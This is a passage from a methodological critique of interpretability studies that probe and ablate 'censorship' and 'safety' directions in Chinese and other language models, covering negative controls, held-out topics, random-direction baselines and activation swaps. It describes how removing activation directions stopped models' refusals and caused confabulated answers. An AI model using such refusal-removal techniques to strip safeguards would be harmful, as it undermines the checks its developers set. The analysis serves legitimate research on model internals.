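A similar calculation works for projections. Take prompts that played no part in computing the direction $\hat r$, and let $D$ be the gap between the groups' average projections, divided by the standard deviation $\sigma_t$ of the projections within a group. Suppose that a hidden trait differs between the groups by $d$ of its own standard deviations, and that its correlation with the projection within each group is $\rho$. If the relationship is linear, a difference of one standard deviation in the trait goes with a difference of $\rho\,\sigma_t$ in the projection. The trait by itself would therefore produce a standardised gap of $\rho d$, and to produce all of the observed gap it would need

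$$d = \frac{D}{\rho}$$

Since $\rho$ can't exceed 1, the hidden trait has to separate the groups at least as well as the projection does.

Published studies often report an AUROC instead of $D$. If the projections in both groups are normally distributed with equal variance, then $D = \sqrt{2}\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{AUROC})$, where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. Sadeghi and Becker also use this conversion. An AUROC of 0.96 corresponds to a $D$ of about 2.5.

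| Correlation of the hidden trait with the projection | Gap needed to produce $D = 2.5$, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| 0.25 | 10.0 |
| 0.50 | 5.0 |
| 0.75 | 3.3 |
| 1.00 | 2.5 |

The gaps in measured traits suggest how large the gaps in hidden traits could realistically be. In the invented balance table for matched prompts, controversy differed by 5.00 standard deviations between sensitive prompts and everyday controls, and by 0.50 after matching. With everyday controls, an equally unbalanced hidden trait with a correlation of 0.5 would fully explain an AUROC of 0.96. With matched controls, a hidden trait with a gap of 0.50 could explain at most a fifth of $D$, even if its correlation were perfect. Whether the hidden traits are as well balanced as the measured ones is a matter of judgement.

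We can also state the bound in activation units. Suppose a hidden trait shifts activations along a direction with cosine $\kappa$ to $\hat r$, and the average projections of the two sets of prompts differ by $G$. To produce the whole difference, the gap in the trait between the two sets must be $G/\kappa$. In the controlled version of the three-feature example, $G$ is 0.62, so a fourth trait with a cosine of 0.5 would need a gap of 1.24, about 70 per cent of the original controversy gap.

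Several weaker traits can add up to the same gap. For example, five traits would together produce a $D$ of 2.5 if they were uncorrelated with each other within the groups and each had a correlation of 0.4 with the projection and a gap of 1.25 standard deviations. The bound also can't rule out a trait that every forbidden topic has and every comparison topic lacks, such as official denial, however large $D$ is. Such a trait doesn't vary within either group, so its standardised gap is infinite.

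## Negative controls and held-out tests for probes

Researchers can look for a hidden confounder without measuring it by repeating the analysis where suppression can't affect the result. If the same effect appears, something else must be causing it. Epidemiologists call such a repeat a negative control. A held-out category test checks whether a probe trained on some topics also works on a topic left out of its training. Frank ran versions of both on probes for political content.

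### Control exposures and control outcomes

Marc Lipsitch, Eric Tchetgen Tchetgen and Ted Cohen popularised the term "negative control" in epidemiology in 2010. In *Negative controls and how to use them*, Bots, Schultze and colleagues (2026) require that a negative control have no causal link to the exposure or outcome under study and be open to the same biases as the original comparison.

A control exposure takes the place of the suspected cause. *Causal models and causal modelling in obesity* gives the example of smoking in pregnancy. A father's smoking hardly affects the womb, but it tends to go with the same family circumstances as a mother's. Birth weight is strongly related to mothers' smoking but not to fathers', which supports a causal effect. Obesity in the child has similar associations with both parents' smoking, so family circumstances are the likelier explanation.

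A control outcome takes the place of the suspected effect. Lipsitch and colleagues discuss research in which flu vaccination seemed to protect older people a great deal. Vaccinated people were also less likely to be hospitalized for an injury, which a flu vaccine can't prevent, so they were probably healthier to begin with.

A negative control for a probe, equivalent to fathers' smoking, is a contrast with no suppression in either group, such as the heated but permitted questions described earlier against bland ones. If a censorship probe separates these groups as well as it separates the original ones, controversy is enough to explain its accuracy.

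For a probe, the negative control that corresponds to injuries is something suppression can't change, measured on the original prompts. One candidate is the wording of the prompts. If a classifier given only the words sorts the prompts as well as the probe does, the probe's accuracy isn't evidence of learned suppression. Another candidate is the activations of a model without political censorship.

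Bots and colleagues cite a review of 184 papers that used negative controls. Only 4.3 per cent of those papers explained why the control should share the biases of the main comparison. Bots and colleagues also warn that a control can show no effect because the sample is too small or because two biases cancel, so they want researchers to decide beforehand what they will count as a null result. According to *Negative controls* (Penning de Vries and Groenwold, 2023), a control may also show an effect when the main comparison has no hidden confounder, for example because of measurement error.

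### Control tasks in language research

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, studied probes that read a word's part of speech from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. A probe with enough capacity could memorise which words are nouns. To measure this, they gave each distinct word a random part-of-speech label and trained the probe on those labels. A word keeps its label wherever it occurs, so a probe can do well only by identifying the word and memorising its label.

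They call the difference between the two accuracies selectivity:

$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on the real task} - \text{accuracy on the control task}$$

A linear probe scored 97.2 per cent on parts of speech and 71.2 per cent on the random labels, giving a selectivity (the difference between the two scores) of 26.0. A small neural network scored 97.3 and 92.8 per cent, a selectivity of 4.5. The network was about as accurate on parts of speech, but far more of its accuracy could have come from memorising.

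*Probing via Prompting* (2022) disputes that success on a control task reflects only a probe's capacity to memorise. Its probe scored 74.48 per cent on random labels, which made it look unselective, but the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. Activations encode which word the model is reading, and a probe may use that information to fit random labels.

The political version would give each topic a random label and test the probe on new questions about the same topics. The probe's accuracy would show how well it can do by recognising topics. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) adds a stricter control. Its probes predict whether copying an internal state from a model's written reasoning into another run will work. Copying works more often for states from early in the reasoning. To test whether the probes relied on position alone,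 the paper shuffled the real labels among states at the same position. All 50 probes did better than their shuffled versions. Their AUROC was higher by an average of 0.284 in a Llama model and 0.263 in a Qwen model.

To control for topic, a researcher can shuffle the labels "suppressed" and "answered" among questions on the same topic. If a probe trained on the real labels beats one trained on the shuffled labels, it has picked up something that varies within topics, so recognizing the topic can't explain its advantage.

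### Perfect accuracy from 48 prompts

In the first version of his paper, from March 2026, Frank trained probes on 24 political prompts and 24 matched controls. The probes separated the two groups with 100 per cent accuracy in all nine main models, at every layer he examined. He also trained probes to separate food from technology, science from history, and geography from music, with eight prompts on each subject. In Qwen3-8B, these probes also reached 100 per cent at all 12 layers he examined. In the same model, he randomly shuffled the labels on the political prompts and their controls 200 times, and probes trained on the shuffled labels still reached 100 per cent from layer 3 onwards.

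All these figures are accuracies on the training prompts, and the dimensions of the space guarantee them. To fit 48 labels exactly, a linear probe has to solve 48 equations, $Xw = y$, with 4,096 weights to choose. As long as the 48 activations are linearly independent, one solution is

$$w = X^{\top}(XX^{\top})^{-1}y$$

Multiplying by $X$ gives back $y$, whatever the labels are. Frank's ridge penalty makes the fit slightly inexact, but the probe still classifies each prompt according to its label unless the penalty is large compared with the differences between activations. That may be why the probe fit shuffled labels less well in the first layers, where the activations at the end of different prompts are probably still very similar.

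If three points on paper don't lie on one line, a straight line can separate the red points from the blue ones however they are coloured. In 4,096 dimensions, a flat boundary can reproduce any two-way labelling of up to 4,097 points in general position. With 8,194 such points, a random labelling still has an even chance of being separable.

Like the political probe, the food and technology probes are trained on few examples in a high-dimensional space, but their contrasting prompts don't differ in controversy as the political ones do. They are therefore useful as negative controls for overfitting, but they can't show whether controversy explains the political result.

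### Accuracy on unseen topics

Testing on new prompts removes the guarantee. When Frank split the 48 prompts into six parts and tested each part with a probe trained on the other five, shuffled labels gave about 50 per cent accuracy, which is chance, while the real labels gave 73 to 100 per cent, depending on the model.

His harder test held out whole topics. He trained a probe on five of the six topics (Tiananmen, Tibet, Xinjiang, Hong Kong, Covid, and Xi Jinping and the party) and tested whether it could separate the sensitive prompts from the controls in the sixth. The table gives the accuracy at each model's best layer and the number of errors out of 48 that this accuracy implies.

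| Model | Accuracy on unseen topics (%) | Errors | Weakest topic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 100 | 0 | None |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 100 | 0 | None |
| GLM-Z1-9B | 100 | 0 | None |
| Qwen3-8B | 97.9 | 1 | Xinjiang |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 97.9 | 1 | Tibet |
| Phi-4-mini | 97.9 | 1 | Tiananmen |
| DeepSeek-R1, 7B distilled | 93.8 | 3 | Xinjiang |
| GLM-4-9B | 91.7 | 4 | Tiananmen |

Frank's listed topic sizes should probably be doubled, since they add up to only half his prompts. His 81 per cent accuracy on Tiananmen fits 13 correct out of 16, twice the listed number, and doubling every topic gives the full 48. The differences between models are also small when counted in errors. Frank credits reasoning training for GLM-Z1's lead over GLM-4, which is a difference of four prompts. *How Alignment Routes*, his follow-up, gives a range of 93.8 to 99.0 per cent for four of the models.

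He picked the best of about 12 layers after seeing the results, which flatters some models more than others. Averaged over a band of middle layers, accuracy was 96.7 per cent in Qwen3-8B but 83.3 per cent in Phi-4-mini and 78.8 per cent in GLM-4-9B. *Excess Separability* (2026), a paper on detecting whether a model has seen test questions in training, has a statistic that allows for such a choice:

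$$T = \max_{\ell}\left[\text{BA}_{\ell} - \text{BA}_{\text{nuis}}\right]$$

$\text{BA}_{\ell}$ is the probe's balanced accuracy at layer $\ell$, the average of its accuracies on the two groups, and $\text{BA}_{\text{nuis}}$ is the balanced accuracy of a classifier that uses only nuisance features. The researcher shuffles the labels a thousand times and recomputes the whole statistic each time, including the choice of layer. A ridge probe's predictions are linear in the labels, so the researcher has to do the slow part of the calculation only once, and the shuffles take seconds on a laptop.

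Beating shuffled labels is only weak evidence that a probe detects the intended property. *A Negative-Control Protocol for Clinical EEG Foundation-Model Benchmarks* (2026) applied this test to a probe that distinguishes people with Alzheimer's disease from healthy people by their brain waves. The probe had an AUROC of 0.860, compared with an average of 0.507 when the diagnoses were shuffled. The paper concludes only that the result depends on the diagnoses, because a probe that detected a trait accompanying the disease would pass the same test.

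### What carries over to a new topic

Frank takes the held-out result as evidence that models encode a general concept of political sensitivity. The result does show that the probe learned more than the names of five topics. But the held-out topics, like the training topics, are all controversial and all concern China, while their controls concern other places. A probe that had learned only to recognise China could therefore score 100 per cent.

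Likewise, a food probe trained on soups and telephones would probably recognise bread and cars, although Frank reports no such test. He also reports no classifier that uses only the words of the political prompts, so his results don't show how well one would do.

Phi-4-mini is close to a negative control. Microsoft had no obvious reason to train it to uphold the Chinese Communist Party's line, and it refused none of Frank's 32 political prompts in English. Yet its probe did as well on unseen topics as the probes for Qwen3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, so high held-out accuracy doesn't require political censorship training. Phi isn't a perfect control, because human reviewers judged 59 per cent of its answers in Chinese evasive, although they agreed less about evasion than about any other category.

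The labels alone should have been enough to tell whether the probes detected topic or suppression. Frank labelled the prompts by topic, so every model's probes were trained on the same labels, with no information about how the model responds.

In his data, however, the two models with low accuracy in the middle layers, Phi-4-mini and GLM-4-9B, are also the two whose Chinese answers the automated judge rated least slanted, at 1.83 and 1.08 out of 5. The other six scored at least 3.54. Censorship training may make political content easier to detect in those layers. But the data covers only eight models and the pattern was noticed after the fact, so this is a hypothesis for a larger study to test.

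*The Entanglement Wall* (Schwarz, 2026) provides direct evidence that a probe for harmful requests can generalise on the wrong trait. Schwarz computed a direction in each of five models by contrasting 100 harmful requests with 100 everyday ones. On new requests of the same broad kinds, the AUROC was 0.996 to 0.999. He then tested the probes on 70 pairs of requests. The two requests in each pair shared a topic, but one asked for help with something harmful and the other with legitimate work. The AUROC fell to between 0.701 and 0.860. With thresholds meant to catch about 95 per cent of harmful requests, the probes caught at least 94 per cent of the harmful requests in the pairs, but also flagged 69 to 99 per cent of the legitimate ones.

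The harmful request scored higher than its partner in 83 to 93 per cent of pairs, so the direction contained some information beyond the topic. In the three models where Schwarz trained new probes on matched pairs, the probes could tell harmful requests from their partners. This information was therefore in the activations, but the broad contrast had failed to isolate it.

Three held-out sets would do the same job for political censorship:

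| Held-out set | Example | Flagged if the probe detects China | Flagged if it detects sensitivity | Flagged if it detects suppression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Controversial but answered | Whether to abolish the death penalty in the United States | No | Yes | No |
| Uncontroversial but suppressed | The Dalai Lama's birthday celebrations | Yes | No | Yes |
| Harmless, about China | How farmers in Yunnan grow tea | Yes | No | No |

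Each reading predicts a different column, provided the model does suppress its answers to the middle set. Liu and colleagues' requests, including those to organise support for the government, could supply further examples. Kimi wrote a practical plan for a lawful petition in a Canadian city, but for Chinese cities it withheld the plan and pointed the user to official channels.

The threshold should be set on the training topics and then kept fixed, as in Schwarz's test. The researcher should also state beforehand what share of prompts the probe can flag and still count as flagging none. A small set can't show that this share is very low. If a probe flags none of 12 independent prompts, the upper 95 per cent confidence limit on the true rate is still 22 per cent. With 60 prompts, it falls to 5 per cent.

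### Eight pairs and 120 pairs

Small prompt sets also distort comparisons between directions. Frank wanted to know whether models use the same internal signal for political censorship as for refusing dangerous requests, so he measured the cosine between his political direction and a safety direction found by contrasting harmful and harmless requests. He first used eight pairs for the safety direction and later 120. The last column of the table gives the width of the 95 per cent interval he got by repeatedly drawing eight pairs at random from the larger set.

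| Model | Cosine, original 8 pairs | Cosine, 120 pairs | Interval width, random sets of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yi-1.5-9B | 0.83 | 0.06 | 0.10 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.14 to 0.45 | At most 0.06 | 0.14 |
| GLM-4-9B | −0.11 | 0.93 | 0.50 |

Frank's intervals favour the earlier explanation that the original eight pairs were unbalanced and not just noisy. If random sets of eight pairs give Yi cosines within a range of about 0.10, chance can hardly explain a drop of 0.77, unless that range was measured at a much more stable layer than the drop was.

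The cosine also depended on the choice of political prompts and the layer. GLM's cosine of 0.93, from an early layer, fell to 0.16 with Frank's broader political set. Even with the original prompts, it declined to 0.51 around layers 15 to 18 and to about zero by layer 26. A single cosine therefore can't establish that a model uses the same signal for both purposes.

A low cosine is also weaker evidence of separate signals than it looks. If the noise in two estimated directions is independent, then approximately

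$$\cos_{\text{measured}} = a\,b\,\cos_{\text{true}}$$

where $a$ and $b$ are the cosines between each estimate and its noise-free version. In the earlier example with 24 matched pairs, that cosine is about 0.56. Two directions estimated that poorly, with a true cosine of 0.5, would have a measured cosine of about 0.16. This matters less for Qwen3-8B, whose political direction barely changed when Frank resampled the prompts.

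His survey of model behaviour had the same problem. With eight prompts, Baidu's ERNIE seemed to censor Western subjects more than Chinese ones, by 50 percentage points. With 32 prompts, it censored Chinese subjects more, by 74 points. This reversal is also too large to be due to chance alone, so the first eight prompts were probably unrepresentative or the replies were faulty.

### Resampling prompts or topics

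Frank used the bootstrap to compute intervals for the cosines. He drew 24 political prompts at random from the original 24, allowing repeats, did the same for the controls and the safety prompts, and recomputed the cosine. He repeated this 1,000 times and took the middle 95 per cent of the results as the interval. The method treats each prompt as an independent draw from all the prompts he might have written.

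But eight questions about Tiananmen are not eight independent draws, because they share an event, a date and a set of associations. If the activations of two prompts on the same topic have a correlation of $\rho$, the variance of the average is larger by a factor of

$$1 + (\tilde m - 1)\rho, \qquad \tilde m = \frac{\sum_k m_k^2}{\sum_k m_k}$$

where $m_k$ is the number of prompts on topic $k$. With the doubled topic sizes inferred above, the sensitive prompts number 8, 4, 4, 4, 2 and 2, so $\tilde m$ is 5. A correlation of 0.5 would triple the variance, and the 24 prompts would be worth only eight independent ones.

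To allow for this, a researcher can resample topics instead of prompts. Each round draws six topics from the original six, with repeats allowed, and keeps all the prompts and matched controls for the topics drawn. Tiananmen would be missing from about a third of the rounds, so the interval would show how much the direction depends on that one event.

Topics are the right unit because a government forbids topics, not individual questions, and because the claim is about forbidden topics in general. Epidemiologists make the same choice when a trial assigns whole hospitals to a treatment, since a thousand patients in two hospitals still provide only one comparison between hospitals. Similarly, another hundred questions about Tiananmen would make the estimate for Tiananmen more precise but add no information about a seventh topic.

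However, six topics are too few for a reliable interval. Liu and colleagues clustered the errors in their main experiment by 18 topics, and they note that one common form of cluster bootstrap gives too many false positives with only four clusters in each group.

A permutation test by topic avoids that problem. *Same Evidence, Different Target* (2026) relabels all the items in a scenario together and refits its probe each time. It also repeats the selection of settings if the original analysis included that step. For Frank's data, a researcher would swap the labels "sensitive" and "control" for whole topics. If the topics shared no feature, the swaps would not systematically change accuracy on unseen topics. Six topics allow 64 combinations of labels, but reversing every label leaves the accuracy unchanged, so only 32 are distinct and the smallest possible p-value is about 0.03. Eighteen topics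 allow 131,072 distinct combinations.

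## Testing what a direction does by intervening on it

A probe can read information from a model's activations that the model never uses. To find out whether a direction affects the answer, researchers change the activations along that direction while the model runs, then compare the answers with and without the change. Both runs use the same prompts, so differences between prompts can't confound the comparison.

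Ablating a contrastive direction shows the combined effect of everything the direction represents, which may include suppression, controversy, country and anything else that differed between the prompts. It doesn't show which of these caused the effect, just as a trial of a pill with three active ingredients doesn't show which ingredient worked.

### Why stopping a refusal is not enough

Ablating a difference of means erases the average difference between the two groups at that layer, whatever it consists of. If the average sensitive prompt differs from the average comparison prompt by $r$, the difference after ablation is

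$$r - (r \cdot \hat r)\,\hat r = 0$$

In the uncontrolled version of the three-feature example, the cosine between $r$ and suppression is only 0.31. Ablating $r$ still removes the whole suppression gap of 0.6, along with the gaps of 1.8 in controversy and 0.5 in rarity. A model could therefore stop refusing after a researcher ablates a direction that mostly represents controversy.

A better test uses prompts that the model suppresses but that are neither controversial nor rare. In the example, such a prompt keeps 91 per cent of its suppression signal when the researcher ablates the uncontrolled vector, but only 5 per cent when the researcher ablates the controlled one. Questions about the Dalai Lama's birthday celebrations could be used as test prompts if the model avoids them.

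Intervening on a direction that represented only sensitivity could still stop refusals, because sensitivity mediates the prompt's effect on refusal. Similarly, a fire alarm goes quiet if someone removes the smoke sensor or cuts the wire to the siren. You can tell which happened by checking whether the alarm still detects smoke.

The equivalent check for a language model is whether it still recognises the topic and knows the facts:

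| Measured after removing the direction | Suppression feature | Sensitive-topic feature | Direction that carries the event's identity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals and slant on forbidden topics | Fall | Fall | Fall |
| Recognition that the topic is sensitive | Intact | Damaged | Damaged |
| Facts about the event | Intact | Intact | Damaged |
| Caution on disputed but permitted topics | Unchanged | Falls | Unchanged |

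The first row can't distinguish the three readings, although it is the one that studies usually report.

After a direction is ablated, a probe that reads it will give every prompt the same score, so it would register a loss of recognition even if the model still recognised the topic by other means. One alternative is to keep the ablation in place and ask the model whether the subject is sensitive in China. Another is to train a new probe on activations from later layers, using disputed but permitted Chinese subjects as controls. Neither test is conclusive, because a model may encode sensitivity in several places, only one of which affects its response.

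It is also easy to misjudge how steering affects a model's knowledge. *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (2026) found that steering reduced a model's factual agreement by 20 per cent, but suggests that the direction may have partly activated refusal without erasing any facts. Asking the model to rank true and false statements partly avoids this problem, because the model doesn't have to write an answer.

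### Ablation in four models

Frank ablated the political direction in four models and classified the content of their answers, which is more informative than counting refusals. The table combines the results for GLM-4-9B, Phi-4-mini and the 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, with 32 answers in each row. The safety direction was found by contrasting harmful and harmless requests.

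| Condition | Accurate | Partly factual | Evasive | Entirely made up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 15 | 5 | 6 | 5 |
| Political direction removed | 17 | 7 | 4 | 4 |
| Safety direction removed | 14 | 11 | 5 | 2 |

Frank concludes that these models answer correctly once the censorship direction is removed. None of them confused one event with another, which is consistent with the direction carrying no factual knowledge. But accurate answers rose only from 15 to 17, and removing a direction with almost no effect would produce similar results. GLM and Phi may have had little censorship to remove.

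By contrast, Qwen3-8B stopped refusing with the political direction removed, but it got the facts wrong. For example, it described Pearl Harbor when asked about Tiananmen, and Waterloo when asked about the Hundred Flowers campaign, in which Mao invited criticism of the party and then punished the critics.

| Qwen3-8B's answer | Political direction removed (% of 96) | Safety direction removed (% of 48) |
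|---|---|---|
| Wrong event | 39 | 0 |
| Wrong date | 20 | 6 |
| Generic filler that loses the topic | 14 | 2 |
| Garbled | 19 | 15 |
| Refusal | 0 | 35 |
| Evasion | 1 | 23 |
| Partly factual | 0 | 13 |
| Accurate | 1 | 0 |

Frank's headline figure is that 72 per cent of the answers were confabulations, meaning the model made things up. He describes these as wrong events and wrong dates, but those two categories add up to only 59 per cent. The rest are generic filler, a category on which his two human coders agreed only weakly when they classified the other three models' answers (kappa = 0.36).

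Under safety ablation, no answer named a wrong event, but only about 13 could have named one, because nearly three-quarters of the answers were refusals, evasions or garbled text. The difference from political ablation is still real. About half of the comparable answers under political ablation named a wrong event, and at that rate the chance of finding none in 13 would be far below 1 per cent.

The pattern in Qwen3-8B therefore fits a direction that carries the event's identity better than it fits one that carries only suppression. Frank thinks this is because the model entangles knowledge of the topic with the policy for handling it, but the prompts could also be responsible. His controls concern other countries, so the political direction probably includes a signal for China. Pearl Harbor and Waterloo are both outside China, so ablation may have removed that signal and left the model with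 a question about a famous event somewhere else.

A direction computed from forbidden and permitted events *within* China would help decide between these explanations. If removing it still led to wrong events, the entanglement would more likely be in the model. Separating the results by ablation strength would also help, because the 96 answers pool several strengths. The garbled text suggests that some strengths damaged the model in general, and a weaker ablation might have stopped the refusals without affecting the facts.

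### Where the ablation results are weakest

Frank reports that removing a direction computed from prompts on a single topic, Tiananmen, reduced Qwen3-8B's refusals from about 100 per cent to zero. Removing a direction computed from his broader set of prompts on eight topics reduced refusals by only about 4 points, he reports, though the rates he gives, 23.6 and roughly 18.4 per cent, differ by about 5. If these rates refer to the same 72 prompts as his control experiments, as the identical starting rate suggests, the drop was three or four refusals.

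He attributes this to dilution, because the broader direction spreads its effect over many topics. That is possible, but averaging over several topics should make a general suppression feature easier to find, since the parts specific to each topic would partly cancel. The weak result suggests that much of the Tiananmen direction's effect came from something specific to Tiananmen, which would also explain the wrong events.

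In the original experiment, four of the eight Tiananmen prompts that Frank used to choose the ablation strength also appeared in the test. He discloses this in the latest version of his paper, from October 2026, and adds a rerun with separate prompts. According to the paper, the rerun confirms that ablation eliminates refusal. But the rerun doesn't replicate the effect, because the model refused none of the ten new test prompts even without ablation. In two of the six settings, the model refused one prompt after ablation.

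### Sentiment, formality and random directions

A researcher also has to show that removing a different direction would not have the same effect. Frank tested three control directions (sentiment, formality and a random one) at six layers in each of five models. The table converts his percentages into numbers of prompts.

| Model | Prompts | Refused before ablation | Refused after political ablation | Largest change with a control direction |
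|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 72 | 17 | 0 | 2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 48 | 6 | 0 | 3 |
| GLM-4-9B | 48 | 5 | 0 | 2 |
| Phi-4-mini | 48 | 3 | 0 | 4 |
| DeepSeek-R1, 7B distilled | 48 | 2 | 0 | 2 |

The evidence is strong for Qwen3-8B, where political ablation removed 17 refusals and no control changed more than two. It is weak for DeepSeek and Phi, because zero refusals in 48 prompts is compatible with a true refusal rate of up to 6 per cent. That is higher than DeepSeek's rate before the ablation and about the same as Phi's.

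The largest control effect was 8.3 percentage points, when removing the sentiment direction at one layer of Phi increased its refusals from 3 to 7. Frank calls this "a single prompt flip", even in the October version, but it is four more refusals. Removing the political direction changed fewer of Phi's answers, and it reduced refusals instead of increasing them. Frank also says that control effects in every other model stayed within his 5.9-point limit, but his table lists 6.3 points for Qwen2.5-7B.

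With 18 control conditions per model, one or two large changes could easily occur by chance, so the Phi result doesn't show that sentiment is linked to refusal. The choice of controls is a more important limitation, because formality and a random direction have little to do with the traits that accompany censorship. To rule out those traits, a researcher would have to compute directions for China, controversy and atrocity from permitted topics, remove them, and show that the refusals continue.

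Frank also removed Qwen3-8B's political direction from GLM, and GLM's refusals went from 5 to 4. He reads this as a sign that the two companies' models route political topics differently. But separately trained models don't share coordinates, and the cosine between this direction and GLM's own political direction was 0.004, so the test amounts to another random control.

### Making random directions comparable

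A random direction of the same length is the standard control because any large enough change to the activations can alter a model's answers. In *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026), a single random direction moved the measured outcome by 6.6 percentage points at one strength and 7.8 at another, similar to Frank's largest control effect. One random direction is therefore not enough to show how large the effects of random directions can be.

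*How Far Can You Steer?* (Raj, 2026) compared each of 109 interventions on four models with 20 random directions. The intended steering vectors increased the probability of the target answer by an average of 12.4 percentage points, while the random directions had an average effect close to zero. Large increases and decreases can average out to near zero, so a study should also report the spread. Refusal was one of Raj's seven target behaviours. Steering towards one behaviour often shifted others, so a change in refusals doesn't establish that a vector represents refusal.

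Two vectors of equal length can disrupt a model to very different degrees. *SteerCheck* (Luo, Liang and Xuan, 2026) matched its controls by disruption rather than length, measuring disruption on neutral text as in Sadeghi and Becker's comparison. It compared 320 random directions with one meant to make Qwen3-14B stick to the truth when a user is wrong. The real direction had an effect of 4.23 on the paper's scale. None of the random directions had an effect that large, but the top 5 per cent had effects above 2.35, more than half that of the real direction.

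Random directions are also a weak baseline, because they are almost perpendicular to the real one. In Luo and colleagues' sample, the cosines had a standard deviation of only 0.014. A direction that outperforms random ones is better than an arbitrary choice, but it could still represent controversy or China, since a random draw would almost never resemble a direction for either.

A stricter control keeps the original prompts but shuffles the labels. For each matched pair, the researcher flips a coin to decide which prompt counts as sensitive, then recomputes the direction. Luo and colleagues found that a quarter of these shuffled directions still had a cosine above 0.5 with the real one, because the two prompts differed in similar ways from pair to pair and the coin flips did not fully cancel those differences. Four of the 320 shuffled directions had a larger effect than the real one, and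 all four had cosines above 0.80 with it. Adding more pairs doesn't fix this, so Luo and colleagues recommend reporting the cosines alongside the effects.

### Varying the strength

Intervening at several strengths shows how a model's behavior changes as the intervention grows. *How Alignment Routes*, Frank's follow-up from April 2026, did this with Qwen3-8B, using 120 political prompts and matched controls. As the experiment subtracted more of the political direction, refusals on Tiananmen fell steadily from eight out of eight to none. This result comes from just eight prompts because Tiananmen was the only one of the 15 topics that the model consistently refused.

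Adding the direction to the matched controls, which ask about other countries, had the opposite effect. The effect depended on the Chinese topic each control was paired with. At the greatest strength, the model refused six of the eight controls paired with internal party politics and six of those paired with Xinjiang. It never refused the ones paired with Hong Kong, but it slanted some of its answers to them.

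Such curves are good evidence that the direction affects the answer, but either a sensitivity signal or a suppression signal would produce them. More informative evidence comes from an exploratory set of 17 prompts that the follow-up did not alter. One question with a score of 8.19 on the detection measure got a factual answer, while another with a score of 7.76 got a refusal. If the signal were the decision to refuse, it should not be stronger for the question that the model answered. This fits a sensitivity signal that contributes to refusal but doesn't determine it, although two prompts are too few to establish that.

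Researchers could better distinguish the two interpretations by plotting recognition and factual accuracy on the same scale as refusals. With a suppression feature, refusals should fall while recognition and accuracy stay level. With a sensitive-topic feature, recognition should fall with refusals or before them.

Strong interventions can also mislead by creating activations that no real prompt would produce. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) found that several common methods do this. The unnatural part of an activation is harmless if it doesn't affect later layers, but it can also activate a pathway that the model never normally uses. The intervention would then give the expected result for the wrong reason.

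Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, tested how often that happens by planting hidden pathways in four language models and then looking for similar effects in unmodified ones. In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8 per cent of successful interventions relied on parts of the network operating outside their normal range. In Qwen2.5-7B, the figure was about 30 per cent for one grammar task, but only when they excluded the genuine direction and then searched for another that worked. Differences of means are probably safer, because nobody optimises them to produce the answer. Liu and Chen's checks may miss pathways in which every unit stays within its normal range.

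### Swapping activations between matched prompts

Researchers can avoid some of these problems by copying an activation from one real prompt into another. *How Alignment Routes* did this for individual attention heads, the components that carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. Each swap used a matched pair, such as a question about Tiananmen Square in 1989 and one about the Berlin Wall in 1989.

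The measure is based on surprisal. For each pair, the model first writes a short answer to the control question. Let $\ell(p)$ be the average surprisal of that answer's tokens when the prompt is $p$, with $s$ for the sensitive prompt and $c$ for the control. The answer is usually less expected after the sensitive prompt, which leaves a gap of $\ell(s) - \ell(c)$. The two tests express the effect of a swap as a share of this gap:

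$$\text{necessity} = \frac{\ell(s) - \ell(s;\, h \leftarrow c)}{\ell(s) - \ell(c)}, \qquad \text{sufficiency} = \frac{\ell(c;\, h \leftarrow s) - \ell(c)}{\ell(s) - \ell(c)}$$

The notation $h \leftarrow c$ means that head $h$ receives its activation from the control prompt. The paper averages the numerator and denominator of each fraction over all pairs before dividing. Necessity measures how much of the gap closes when the head's activation from the sensitive prompt is replaced this way, and sufficiency measures how much of the gap appears when that activation is inserted into the run on the control prompt.

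The strongest of the ten heads tested in Qwen3-8B had a necessity of 1.1 per cent and a sufficiency of 0.3 per cent. Neither word has its everyday meaning here, since nearly 99 per cent of the gap remained after the swap. None of 10,000 random reversals of the pairs gave a combined score as high, but this statistically clear result shows only that the effect isn't zero. An early version of the paper called the head "causally necessary", while the revised version calls it a trigger candidate.

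The paper argues that a small trigger can matter if later heads amplify it. Switching this head off reduced the contributions of five of six selected later heads by 5 to 26 per cent. As a check, ten random heads at similar depths were also switched off, using 20 of the pairs. The average reduction was 10.5 per cent for the original head and 3.9 per cent for the random heads, whose maximum was 7.7 per cent. This supports the claim, but a comparison with ten random heads can't give a p-value below 1/11, or about 0.09.

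These tests don't separate topic from suppression either. An answer about the Berlin Wall is surprising after a question about Tiananmen even if the model discusses both freely, so a head that only carried the name of the event would pass both tests. Qwen3-8B refused only 9 of the 120 sensitive prompts, so most of the gap can't come from refusals, although some may come from slant. The head also attends to the politically sensitive word in the prompt, as a head that identifies the topic would.

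*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book-length theory of deep learning, lists swapping correlated variables together as one of the main risks of this method. To reduce this risk, a researcher could swap activations between a suppressed question and an answered one about the same event. The researcher could then measure the effect by comparing an accurate answer about that event with a refusal, so that the topic stays the same throughout. The researcher would also need to check the model's written answers, because *How Alignment Routes* warns that its internal measures are no substitute for them.

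Swapping or ablating a direction can reveal a connection to another direction that the angle between them does not show. *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* (2026) distinguishes overlap between directions from dependence during the computation. In Qwen3-8B, the safety and political directions are almost perpendicular, yet ablating the safety direction appears to reduce political censorship. Frank reports that it removes the censorship, which is too strong, since 58 per cent of the answers in his table were still refusals or evasions. If the ablation did reduce censorship, the two signals must interact somewhere later in the model.

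### Scoring slant as well as refusal

An intervention that replaces refusals with propaganda hasn't removed suppression. A study that counts only refusals would miss this, and it would have nothing to count in the Qwen3.5 models, which give slanted answers to the sensitive questions instead of refusing. But slant is harder to score than refusal, and researchers usually use another AI model to score it.

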